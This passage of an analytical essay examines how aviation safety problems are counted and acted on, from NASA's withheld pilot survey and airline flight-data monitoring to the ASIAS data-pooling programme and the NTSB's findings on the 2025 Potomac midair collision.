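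The number of flights is easy to look up, but the share of events that get reported is hard to estimate because that requires another way to count the events. Researchers have done this roughly for bird strikes, and GAO cites an estimate that up to 80% of them never reach the FAA's wildlife strike database. A misread chart or a misheard clearance may leave no trace apart from what the crew remember.

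Reports are much better evidence that something can happen, and often of why, than of how often it happens. The two pilots at Los Angeles explained that they had hurried to get the tail clear of one runway and that the line before the next runway came up quickly. An engineer could act on that without knowing how often it happens. But a rate helps in deciding whether to fix this problem or another one, and in finding out whether a fix worked.

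### A survey to find the rates

NASA tried to get the rates by interviewing a sample of pilots, in a project called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). In 1997 a White House commission had set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal air accidents by a factor of five within ten years, and NASA wanted a way to track the less serious events that might lead to them. It planned to survey pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants permanently, but it surveyed only pilots, nearly all of them from airlines.

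GAO gives the fullest account of the design. Interviewers completed 25,720 telephone interviews with airline pilots from the spring of 2001 until December 2004. They asked each pilot how many hours and flights the pilot had flown in a recent period, then asked about a range of events, from bird strikes and severe turbulence to fires and engine failures, and how often each had happened in that time. The researchers addressed two of the three difficulties with ASRS by drawing pilots at random from a list and recording how much each had flown. They used a fixed questionnaire and promised anonymity to try to deal with the third.

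To test how well pilots remembered their flights, the researchers asked five pilots to list every take-off and landing of the past four weeks from memory, then again from their logbooks. The survey's methodologist concluded that asking about the past week would give the most accurate answers. But few pilots experience a rare event in any given week, so the team eventually settled on 60 days.

They also calculated that about 8,000 interviews a year would be enough to detect a 20% change from one year to the next for roughly half of the main questions. To detect such a change in something as rare as a complete engine failure, they would have needed about 40,000. Even a well-funded survey is therefore least able to detect changes in the events closest to an accident.

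Some of the survey's early results looked sensible. The rate at which pilots left the cockpit to deal with disruptive passengers fell from roughly 800 per 100,000 flight hours before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to roughly 300 afterwards. This suggests the survey could detect a large change in what crews did, but it doesn't show whether either figure was accurate.

### Twice as many as the FAA counted?

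The public learned of NAOMS in October 2007 from an Associated Press (AP) story, which CBS News ran as *NASA Mum, But Airline Mishaps More Common*. It reported that the pilots' answers gave at least twice as many bird strikes, runway incursions and near collisions in the air as the government's other records. The AP's source was one unnamed person who knew the results. There is firmer evidence that some large gap existed, because FAA officials had objected at a briefing in April 2003 that NASA's numbers were dramatically different from their own.

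The two agencies were often counting different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the FAA was missing half of the events or more. NAOMS interviewers asked about every bird strike, while the FAA required pilots to report only those that caused significant damage. The survey was therefore likely to find more bird strikes than the FAA's database recorded.

A survey of pilots can also count the same near collision twice, a problem GAO mentions in general terms. Suppose airliners make 1,000 flights and there are 10 near collisions, each between two of them. Then 20 flights have been in a near collision, and a perfectly accurate survey of pilots would find a rate of 2%. Multiplying that rate by the number of flights gives 20 near collisions instead of 10. NASA's contractor, Battelle, scaled up the rates with national figures for hours and flights in its early presentations. It is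 unclear whether Battelle corrected for double counting, but an uncorrected estimate could be double the true figure even if every pilot remembered perfectly.

For these reasons, the AP's figure is weak evidence that flying was twice as dangerous as the FAA believed. It is better evidence that official counts of minor events were far from complete, which the bird-strike research also suggests.

### Why NASA withheld the results

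The AP had spent 14 months trying to get the data under the Freedom of Information Act. Thomas Luedtke, a senior NASA official, wrote in his final refusal that releasing the data could affect "the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," the airlines. He also cited the pilots' confidentiality. NASA then told Battelle to return the project's data and delete it from Battelle's computers by 30 October.

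Congress held a hearing the day after that deadline. The hearing record, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Aviation Safety* (2008), undermines the commercial argument. The committee's staff could not find anyone at NASA or Battelle who could say what commercially sensitive information the data contained, and NASA had no record of anyone in the industry objecting to the data's release. The public could already read about near misses in the ASRS database, in much more alarming detail than in a table of survey answers.

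Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, relented and promised to publish the data by the end of the year, once NASA had removed anything that could identify a pilot, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *NASA to Release Pilot Survey; Hall Urges Balance of Transparency, Confidentiality* (2007). He said he regretted any impression that the agency had put commercial interests ahead of safety. *House Continues To Push Griffin on Air Safety Data* (Cowing, 2007) reports that the committee's leaders complained two weeks later that NASA now wanted up to a year to finish the job.

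The confidentiality argument was stronger. NASA feared that someone could identify a pilot by combining the answers with other records, even though Battelle had removed names within 24 hours of each interview and interviewers had not asked for the dates of events or the airlines involved. The Air Line Pilots Association also opposed releasing the raw data, though it favoured analysing them. GAO thought airline pilots were unlikely to be identified and pointed out that other agencies let approved researchers use sensitive data under strict conditions. NASA could have done the same, or published totals, without exposing anyone.

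### How good the data were

GAO judged the survey a successful proof of concept, soundly planned and carefully prepared, but criticized mainly its sample. The researchers drew names from the FAA's public register of pilots. In 2000 the FAA began letting pilots remove themselves from the register, and the union sent its members a form letter for doing so. The register also did not show who worked for an airline, so the team looked for pilots with certain qualifications, including a flight engineer's certificate. This left about 36,000 names to represent perhaps 100,000 airline pilots, and the sample included too many captains and too many pilots of the largest aircraft.

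The response rate was also lower than it first appeared. Officials on the project told the AP that 80% of pilots had taken part, but that figure left out the quarter of the sample whom interviewers never located. GAO put the rate at between 64% and 67%. That is still respectable for a telephone survey, but nobody checked whether the missing pilots differed from the rest.

The secrecy that protected pilots made their answers harder to use. A pilot who reported a bird strike and had flown two types of aircraft in the past 60 days could not tell the interviewer which type had hit the bird. Analysts therefore could not reliably separate the risks of large and small aircraft, which they needed to do because the sample included too many large aircraft. ASRS has a similar problem because it destroys its original reports, although an analyst can telephone the reporter first.

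GAO concluded that nobody had established the accuracy of the survey's rates or trends, and that NASA could not restart the survey without changes. Later in 2009, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* was harsher. According to *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009), the council found that faults in several parts of the design made the data unreliable, and that nobody should use them to measure rates or trends. A biased sample can still reveal a trend if the bias stays constant, but the bias in this survey may have changed, because pilots could leave the register throughout.

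Better sampling might not have saved the project, because the FAA, which NASA had expected to be its main user, never accepted that pilots' recollections could produce reliable rates. The FAA asked for more detailed questions about causes, but NASA refused most of the changes because new wording would have made answers hard to compare over time. Two working groups meant to settle whether the data were valid never saw the raw answers and disbanded without agreeing. GAO advised that the planners of any future survey agree in writing with its intended users, before the first interview, on what those users would do with the results.

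## Recording what nobody reports

NASA's survey relied on pilots' memories of the previous 60 days. For many kinds of event, the aircraft's recordings are a better source. An airliner records its speed, height and engine settings throughout every flight. An airline that collects these recordings can count fast or steep approaches even if the pilots didn't report them or notice anything wrong. This is flight-data monitoring, which the FAA calls Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA).

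British airlines began analysing recordings of ordinary flights in the 1960s and 1970s. Most American airlines started much later, after the FAA launched a demonstration programme with volunteers in 1995. The standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, now require airlines to monitor flight data from aircraft heavier than 27 tonnes. In the United States, monitoring was still voluntary in 2026, according to the FAA. *Preventive Fusion* (Rosenkrans, 2008) counted 20 US airlines that routinely analysed their flight data, against 61 that ran ASAPs.

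### From the aircraft to the analyst

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a guide for airlines, describes how data get from an aircraft's sensors to someone who can act on them. The sensors feed the flight data recorder, which is required by law and can survive a crash. Many aircraft also carry a quick access recorder, which lets staff retrieve the data easily. By 2004, some of these could store more than 2,000 different values, usually sampling each every second.

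At that time, mechanics typically removed the disk or memory card during a scheduled check, every 3 to 20 days, and sent it to the airline's safety office. The delay matters if the airline wants to ask the crew about an approach, because they may have flown many others since. Wireless links, which were new then, make it unnecessary to remove and send the disk or card.

At the office, software compares the recorded values with limits the airline has chosen. A value beyond a limit is called an exceedance. Airlines often set several limits for the same value so they can concentrate on the worst cases. In the FAA's example, the software counts every flight that banks more than 45 degrees, but the airline might individually investigate only those that reach 60.

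An analyst then has to reject the false exceedances. Some come from a faulty sensor, and others from real movements that involved no mistake. For example, if a crew lines up with one runway and then sidesteps to land on a parallel one, the recording shows a large deviation from the first runway's centreline. The FAA warns that validation tends to take much longer than airlines expect, and that three to six months usually pass between the first recordings and the official start of a programme. It also warns that changing the definition of an exceedance can distort a trend. NASA had refused to reword its survey for much the same reason.

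The system hides the crew's identity early in the processing. Only a "gatekeeper", usually an airline captain chosen by the pilots' union, can look up who flew a flight, and only for a limited time. Nobody may contact the crew without the gatekeeper's agreement, and normally the gatekeeper contacts them. The airline can therefore learn why a landing approach went wrong without the pilots' managers finding out who flew it.

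### An example with 10,000 approaches

On a stable approach, an aircraft descends steadily towards the runway at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. In 2009 ASIAS, the programme that pools airlines' data, agreed limits with 22 airlines for identifying unstable approaches. Rosenkrans (2009), in *Common Cause*, lists those for the last 500 feet:

| What the software checks | What counts as a breach |
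|---|---|
| Landing gear | Not down and locked |
| Flaps | A change of more than 2 degrees |
| Engine thrust | Average compressor speed below 35% for 5 seconds or more |
| Descent rate | More than 1,500 feet per minute for 3 seconds or more |
| Speed | More than 30 knots above the reference landing speed, or any amount below it, for 3 seconds or more |
| Height | More than one dot above or below the glide slope for 5 seconds or more |
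| Alignment | More than one dot from the runway centreline for 5 seconds or more |

The glide slope is a radio beam that marks the correct descent path, and a dot is one division on the cockpit instrument that shows how far the aircraft is from that path. Analysts use these limits only to count flights afterwards. Crews follow their airline's own rules for when to abandon an approach.

Suppose an airline checks 10,000 approaches against these limits. All the numbers that follow are invented.

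- The software flags 400 approaches. The analyst rejects 50 as false, which leaves 350, or 3.5%.
- One runway accounts for 500 of the approaches and 100 of the breaches. Its rate is 100 ÷ 500 = 20%.
- The other runways together account for 9,500 approaches and 250 breaches. Their rate is 250 ÷ 9,500 = 2.6%.

If the first runway were like the others, the airline would expect about 13 breaches there. The gatekeeper finds that 80 different captains flew the 100 unstable approaches, and that the same captains rarely breach the limits elsewhere. The rate is also high in every type of aircraft the airline flies there. The pilots and the aircraft are unlikely to be the main cause, so the airline should look at the approach procedure. AVweb's *FOQA* gives a similar hypothetical case, in which one flight in five descends too fast on a particular approach, which leads to a review of the procedure's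 design.

The recordings still don't show what is wrong with the procedure. Pilots might explain that in their reports, for instance by writing that controllers keep them too high until the last few miles. If the controllers then change their practice and the next 500 approaches include 25 breaches, the recordings will show that the rate has fallen from 20% to 5%. Counts of ASRS reports can't measure the effect of a fix like this.

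### What fixed limits miss

Fixed limits detect only dangers that somebody thought to define. None of the limits in the table would have applied to the United crew who flew at 1,800 feet on the way into Dulles in October 1974, because those limits cover only the last 500 feet of an approach. An airline would have needed a limit for height above the ground much farther from the airport, and United had not recognised the hazard of flying too low there.

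The FAA's guide describes another method that doesn't use such limits. The software takes the same measurement on every flight, such as the highest speed on final approach, and analysts look at how the values are distributed. They may notice that a whole fleet has begun to fly faster before many of its aircraft cross any limit. People still have to decide what to measure, though ASIAS has tried to make this less necessary with software that searches for unusual flights and trends.

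ASIAS's *Safety Topics* (2025) includes a preliminary analysis of "line up and wait", an instruction to enter the runway and hold there until the controller clears the take-off. The longer an aircraft held before it began to roll, the more often undesirable events followed, such as another crew having to abandon a landing. Waiting on the runway is normal and breaks no limit, so a count of exceeded limits would probably not reveal this pattern. The longer waits may not have caused these events, since busy periods could produce both.

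### Why pilots agreed to it

Pilots had good reason to fear monitoring, because a recorder captures their mistakes whether or not they file a report. Airlines and pilots' unions supported the American trials, but told the FAA that they would not continue unless a regulation stopped the agency from using the data to punish them. In 2000 Congress ordered the FAA to propose such a regulation.

The result was 14 CFR 13.401, which took effect in November 2001. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule for ASRS reports has no exception for deliberate violations. The FAA had wanted to keep the right to use flight data in "remedial" enforcement, but dropped that provision from the final rule.

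In return, an airline must give the FAA summary statistics and report each correction it makes. If the airline fails to correct a danger or a continuing pattern of violations that its data reveal, the FAA can withdraw its approval of the programme. The airline loses protection for any data it collects afterwards. An airline may run a programme without FAA approval, but the rule does not protect the data.

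Protection therefore depends partly on whether the airline acts on what it finds. ASRS cannot set such a condition, because a pilot who reports confusing taxiway markings usually cannot repaint them. Anyone designing a similar system for companies might copy this condition, since a company can usually correct its own procedures. Its weakness is that the FAA must know enough about the airline's data to recognise when the airline has failed to act.

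The FAA has limited access to the data. Under its 2004 guidance, an airline's local inspectors meet the airline at least quarterly, usually on its premises, to review trends and planned corrections. They normally leave without a copy of the data. The airline also removes its name from any statistics it sends to the FAA, unless it chooses to be identified.

The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) uses Part 193 of the same regulations to protect information that the agency receives from approved programmes. This reassures airlines, but outsiders can't check the results as they can with ASRS reports. In 2008 and 2009 only the ASIAS board and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government and industry group that chooses safety measures, used the results of ASIAS's studies.

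### How ASIAS joins recordings to reports

The FAA launched ASIAS in October 2007, 14 months after the wrong-runway crash in Lexington, Kentucky. Jay Pardee, who directed the FAA's safety analysis, told Rosenkrans that the agency had since found 116 earlier wrong-runway events in its records. "We did not see the Lexington accident coming," he said. The analysts identified 22 contributing factors and nine airport layouts that made the mistake more likely. Pardee thought any single airline's data would have revealed at most one such event.

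This is often a good argument for pooling data, but it fits the Kentucky case poorly. Most of the 5.4 million records the analysts searched came from ASRS, the NTSB and the FAA's accident and incident database, so the government already held them. The analysts found the 116 events because they now knew what to look for and had software that could search the text in ten days. ASIAS could help with the next unexpected hazard only if it also found patterns nobody had asked about.

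The designers of ASIAS tried to pool the data without asking airlines to hand over their recordings:

- Each airline keeps its original data on a server at its own premises.
- Software there removes identities, combines the data and sends the result through an encrypted one-way link to MITRE, a research organisation that the FAA funds.
- MITRE acts as the intermediary between the airlines and the FAA. A written agreement with each airline specifies how it may use the data, and allows it to use them only for safety.
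- A board with one chair from the FAA and one from an airline decides what to study.
- Analysts combine the airlines' data with radar tracks, weather records, maps of the terrain and reports from pilots and controllers.

Seven airlines had joined ASIAS by April 2008 and 22 by August 2009. Those 22 accounted for about 75% of the previous year's commercial flights, and ASIAS could by then draw on more than 5 million recorded flights and 50,000 ASAP reports.

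ASIAS combined pilots' reports, flight data and radar tracks to study collision-avoidance warnings. When two aircraft get too close, onboard equipment can warn a crew to climb or descend. ASIAS mapped 38,100 of these warnings, from a database that then covered about 3 million flights. The analysts started with pilots' reports, but these didn't give exact locations. Flight data supplied many of the locations and showed that crews had responded properly in the vast majority of cases. Radar tracks showed what other aircraft were nearby. Southwest Airlines had studied its own warnings before, but could never tell what had set them off.

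The secrecy that persuaded airlines to take part also made the analysis harder. Analysts could compare groups of reports with groups of recordings, but they could not match a pilot's report to the recording of the same flight. Michael Basehore, who managed ASIAS, told Rosenkrans that this was "not going to happen with de-identified data". An airline can learn more from its own data if the gatekeeper can ask the crew what happened.

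Knowing where the warnings occurred did not provide a remedy either. Many came from crowded airspace in the Northeast, and Pardee expected them to be hard to reduce without redesigning that airspace.

Recordings show how often aircraft descended too fast, and by how much, but only a pilot's report can reveal that the captain had misread a chart. Southwest's analysts assumed that their ASAP reports did not reflect the true number of events, and used them only to look for long-term changes.

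### Terrain warnings near Oakland

In December 2007, the ASIAS board chose its first problem to study, a series of unexplained terrain warnings at airports near mountains. Oakland, on San Francisco Bay, became the best-known example. The warnings came from terrain awareness and warning systems, a more advanced version of the equipment that the FAA ordered for all airliners after Flight 514. These systems compare an aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map and alert the crew if they are in danger of hitting the ground. Crews were getting these alerts on approaches where they were in no immediate danger.

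The analysts plotted the warnings from flight data, then added radar tracks, terrain maps and the controllers' minimum vectoring altitudes. These are the lowest altitudes controllers may assign when steering aircraft by radar, normally 1,000 or 2,000 feet above the highest obstacle in the area. On one day at one airport, at least six arriving aircraft went below one of these minimums. Controllers had given some crews sharp turns or steep descents that made it hard to level off in time.

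Some of the minimum altitudes were unsuitable for the terrain. Don Gunther, head of safety at Continental Airlines and co-chair of the ASIAS board, said no airline would have discovered this from its own analysis of the warnings. Only the FAA could correct the altitudes. Pilots' charts sometimes showed a higher minimum than controllers were using, a mismatch that had also confused crews approaching Dulles in 1974.

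The false alarms were dangerous because crews who got used to ignoring them might also ignore a real one. Tim Logan of Southwest said some of the airline's crews had decided there was no hazard and continued their approach.

CAST adopted measures in August 2009 and urged airlines to update their warning software and install satellite positioning. CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018) records that the FAA reviewed the altitudes at the highest-priority airports and made the changes it found necessary. CAST estimated this work would take the equivalent of two full-time staff. The FAA also tested a new approach at Oakland that used more precise navigation to guide aircraft around the high ground, and looked for the same pattern of warnings at other airports.

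Pardee predicted that the measures could eliminate more than 98% of the unnecessary warnings, but progress was slower than this suggests. CAST's *TAWS and RNAV Visual or Other Procedures* (2018) shows that the deadline for new approach procedures moved from February 2011 to the end of 2014. CAST's target was for every airport to have fewer than three warnings, or a rate below 5 per 100,000 flights, in two consecutive reviews. In the year to August 2014, 32 airports still met neither condition. CAST closed the work in 2017 because warnings had fallen at all the airports it was monitoring, a weaker result than its target required.

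CAST's records confirm that pooled data led to corrections at these airports without a crash there first. They don't show that the corrections prevented a crash. They also don't show which measure reduced the warnings most, because the new altitudes, procedures and software were introduced over the same years.

It is also unclear whether recordings or pilots' reports first revealed the problem. In 2008 Rosenkrans credited flight data with revealing the clusters of warnings, but a year later Pardee told him that the study had started because pilots complained in ASAP reports. CAST's records support Pardee's account. The pilots' reports probably led the board to act, while the recordings showed where the problem was. An organisation that collected only recordings might have seen the clusters and dismissed them as false alarms.

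The two sources are still useful together. In July 2025 ASIAS published an analysis of rising reports of low-altitude alerts and terrain warnings. Reports may have risen because pilots and controllers became more aware of the risk, or because there were more flights after the pandemic. But ASIAS also found that the rate of one type of terrain warning during approach and landing rose slightly between May 2019 and April 2024, which neither explanation accounts for. The figures are provisional and the data incomplete, so they are weak evidence that the danger itself has grown.

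### Whether monitoring makes flying safer

Exceedances have fallen at some operators after they began monitoring. At one operator of Learjet 60 business jets, the rate fell significantly between 2006 and 2010 as pilots received quarterly reports on the fleet's data. Southwest also saw more stable approaches, fewer unnecessary terrain warnings and better responses to the remaining warnings.

These results suggest that pilots changed how they flew, and fewer unstable approaches should mean fewer bad landings. But the results don't measure how many accidents the programmes prevented. The FAA considered it "almost impossible" to put a monetary value on accidents prevented by monitoring, because nobody knows how many there were. A pilot who knows the limit for descent rate can also stay just inside it without becoming much safer.

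An airline can see its own rate improve without knowing whether the rate is good. Don Carter, who managed Southwest's flight-safety programmes, said the airline had previously had to guess. ASIAS began giving each member its own rates of unstable approaches and warnings beside the combined rates for all members. Rosenkrans found that even these comparisons were difficult, because the airlines flew different aircraft to different airports and their equipment recorded data of different quality. An airline with little experience might also unknowingly send in false exceedances.

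The FAA's guide makes the same point about the agency's own use of the statistics. To draw sound conclusions from them, an analyst needs to know the airline's routes, aircraft and procedures, and how it measures each event. But the FAA often receives the data without the airline's name, so it may have to rely on the airline to interpret them. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins proposes that AI companies pool data from their systems in a similar way. Logs of what AI agents do would be the closest equivalent to flight recordings. Analyzing them would probably take a lot of work, since Logan said Southwest's analysts spent most of their time checking that what they saw in the data was real and mattered for safety.

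## Acting on warnings

Reports and recordings prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Pilots, controllers and radar had recorded close calls between airliners and helicopters there for years.

To understand why a warning does or doesn't lead to a change, it helps to ask who knew about the danger, who could have removed it, what removing it would have required them to give up, and what happened in the end. The answers are unusually complete for the Washington collision because the NTSB spent a year investigating it and looked closely at what people had known beforehand.

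### The collision over the Potomac

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the analysis from the agency's final report. American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was arriving from Wichita with 64 people aboard. Its crew expected to land on runway 1, but the tower asked them to switch to runway 33, and the path to that runway crosses the east bank of the Potomac. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the same bank on Helicopter Route 4, where the maximum altitude was 200 feet. The helicopter's pilot was taking an annual flying test with night-vision goggles.

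About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but the word "circling" did not come through on their radio. Five airliners were approaching from the south in the dark. The instructor aboard the helicopter said he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to watch another aircraft and keep clear of it, with no minimum distance. The controller agreed. The NTSB thought the instructor had probably got into the habit of giving this answer before he had found the aircraft.

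A conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. The instructor again said he could see the jet. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The jet's pilots noticed the helicopter about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew never realised they were about to hit anything.

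The jet's collision-avoidance equipment announced "traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. But below 900 feet it gives a descending crew no instruction to climb or level off, and PSA had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on the first announcement alone.

The helicopter was about 78 feet above its limit, and the NTSB partly blamed the Army for not telling pilots how far off their altimeters could be. But the route would have been dangerous even if the crew had kept to the limit. A helicopter at the 200-foot limit over the shoreline passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33, and the gap was smaller if the helicopter strayed over the river.

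### What the records showed

The most widely quoted figures come from the NTSB's preliminary findings. FlightGlobal reported that airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

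Other records gave very different numbers. Price (2026) compared them for the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Two of the systems in the table below belong to the FAA. Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) automatically flags encounters that may be dangerous, and the Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System (PDARS) stores radar tracks.

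| Record | What it counted near the airport | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance equipment | Commands to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 a month |
| ARIA | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |
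| PDARS | Airplane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 a month |
| PDARS | Airplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 a month |

The radar tracks also showed that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limits at least once.

ASIAS supplied the first estimates of close encounters, but later estimates conflicted with them, so the NTSB formed a group to document the data. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and each system used its own. For example, a helicopter 400 feet directly below an airliner counts as an encounter within 500 feet but not as one of the 85 closest, which require less than 200 feet of vertical separation. The systems also covered different aircraft. PDARS counted only helicopters on two routes, while the commands to climb or descend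 apparently included some triggered by other airplanes. The preliminary report attributed at least one command a month to a helicopter.

Pilots' reports gave the lowest count, since pilots don't notice or report every close call. The NTSB knew of close calls in other reporting systems too, so it put the true number of reports above 18 a year.

Even the averages need some care. PDARS recorded 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet. At the average of 65.6 a month, that comes to 62 months of data, but the stated period lasts 86 months, so some months are presumably missing.

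Not all of the 15,214 encounters were near misses. The NTSB's preliminary report recorded 944,179 commercial flights to or from the airport in the same period, or one encounter for every 62 flights. Controllers had to keep aircraft at least a mile and a half apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically unless pilots were using visual separation. Most of the encounters were therefore probably legal, and the total mainly shows how heavily the airport relied on pilots to avoid each other. It is also unclear how unusual the total was, since nobody has published the same count for comparable airports.

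The 85 closest encounters, about one in 11,000 flights, are much harder to dismiss. Together with the 75-foot gap and the helicopters flying above their altitude limit, they gave the FAA enough reason to question the route.

Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. But the total matches ARIA's average of 390 a month over 39 months, so it almost certainly came from the FAA's automatic system. This strengthens her criticism, because the FAA did not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

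### Who knew, and who could act

Controllers at the airport knew the most about the danger. In May 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the 2025 collision. The controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 or closing the part beside the airport. The group made similar proposals in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted the idea.

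The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots", where pilots should take particular care, on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because the term applied to places on the ground, such as confusing taxiway junctions, and was not in the specification for this kind of chart, though the agency could presumably have used a different term.

The power to move the route lay with the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control. It also had access to nearly all the data, but missed the danger in several ways:

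- ARIA produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and two aircraft could pass very close to each other without breaking one.
- The FAA had not used its radar archive to look for close encounters or for helicopters above their limit.
- FAA rules required a review of the helicopter routes every year. The agency could not produce records of any such review for Washington.
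- Inspectors had seen helicopters pass close to arriving jets without a controller telling either crew. Managers did not treat this as a sign that the controllers had too much traffic.
- In 2023 the facility that directs aircraft towards the airport asked for fewer arrivals. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political".

The Army could have taught its pilots about altimeter errors and checked how high they flew. It didn't know there was a problem, because it didn't routinely analyse flight data from its helicopters and hadn't joined ASIAS. The safety manager of the brigade said the brigade's pilots had filed no reports of near collisions in the air. The pilots told investigators they felt free to raise safety concerns with their officers, so fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the lack of reports. Understaffing may partly explain it.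 The battalion's safety officer, who was also a pilot, devoted about three quarters of his safety work to ground safety and occupational health.

Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off alerts in airliners. When one of them found out, it changed its procedures. PSA belonged to ASIAS, but it couldn't see the FAA's radar-based data and often reviewed its own alerts several months late. Investigators interviewed four of its pilots, and only one had specific knowledge of the helicopter routes.

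The NTSB concluded that limited access to data had made it harder to recognise the danger. This is true of PSA and the Army, but it doesn't explain the Air Traffic Organization's failure. The controllers had identified where the danger was and proposed the right remedy without ARIA, but nobody above them was required to decide on the proposal and give a reason.

### How the close calls became routine

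Visual separation had worked so many times that people stopped treating it as risky. The NTSB used the term "normalization of deviance", which the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. It means people gradually depart from a rule or standard, and the departure seems more acceptable each time nothing goes wrong.

The rule at Washington required pilots to find the other aircraft before asking for visual separation. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered the controller before finding the traffic if he knew it was far away. Controllers had also begun acting before pilots confirmed a sighting. In November 2024, two months before the collision, inspectors heard a controller tell arriving crews that a helicopter had them in sight before its pilot had said so. The controller was probably right most of the time, but visual separation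 depended on the pilot watching the correct aircraft, and the controller had no independent way to check that.

Frequent alerts had a similar effect. A 2007 study cited by the NTSB estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts that require no new action. In the half hour before the collision, an alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. He took about six seconds to respond to the last alert, partly because he was talking to another helicopter. The equipment gave the same alert for a minor conflict as for an imminent collision.

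### What a remedy would have cost

The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision. It could evidently have closed the section quickly at any time since 2013, but controllers would then have had to make helicopters wait more often and sometimes order airliners to abandon a landing, which would have added to their work. Police and medical helicopters would also have needed another way through.

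Known people would have borne these costs every day, but nobody could identify the passengers whose lives the proposals would have saved. The working group's members never learned whether that was why the FAA rejected their proposals.

A display of nearby traffic in every cockpit would have cost much more. Aircraft near busy airports must already broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but they aren't required to carry the receiver, ADS-B In. The NTSB calculated that a receiver with spoken alerts would have warned the jet's crew about the helicopter 59 seconds before the collision. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), the board had been recommending since 2008 that the receivers be compulsory. In November 2024 the FAA responded to a related recommendation by saying it would not pursue further requirements.

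The NTSB found that the Army helicopter's failure to broadcast its position did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no receiver for the broadcast. Much of the public argument has been about this failure.

### What has changed since

The NTSB put the FAA's placement of the route first in its statement of the probable cause. It added that the agency had failed to review its routes and data, failed to act on recommendations and relied too much on visual separation. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board approved 50 recommendations in January 2026, of which 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army. The full list is in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. Several would make it easier to recognise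 and act on a warning:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen.
- It should tell everyone involved in a near collision soon enough for them to use the data.
- It should carry out the yearly reviews of helicopter routes, and design routes that keep helicopters vertically clear of approach paths.
- It should require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast their position.
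- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters and find out why its pilots don't file reports.

The FAA acted fastest where it only had to issue an order. Besides closing the section of Route 4, it cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026 (UA.News, *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*, 2026). It also told controllers near busy airports to separate helicopters from airplanes by radar instead of relying on pilots to see each other. Walsh's *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent* (2026) reported in November that the agency was making these restrictions permanent.

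The FAA also responded to a new near miss in May 2025, when two airliners had to abandon their landings because a Black Hawk had come too close to the airport. It suspended Army training flights there. Before January, the same event might have been just another entry in ARIA. CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights* reported in November 2026 that the Army planned to restart the flights, possibly on 1 December, though the FAA said it had received no formal request.

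Measures that need new equipment or the military's consent have moved more slowly. In September 2026 the NTSB classified 11 of the FAA's 33 responses as unacceptable, according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. The board singled out the response on ADS-B In, in which the FAA did not say whether it intended to write a rule.

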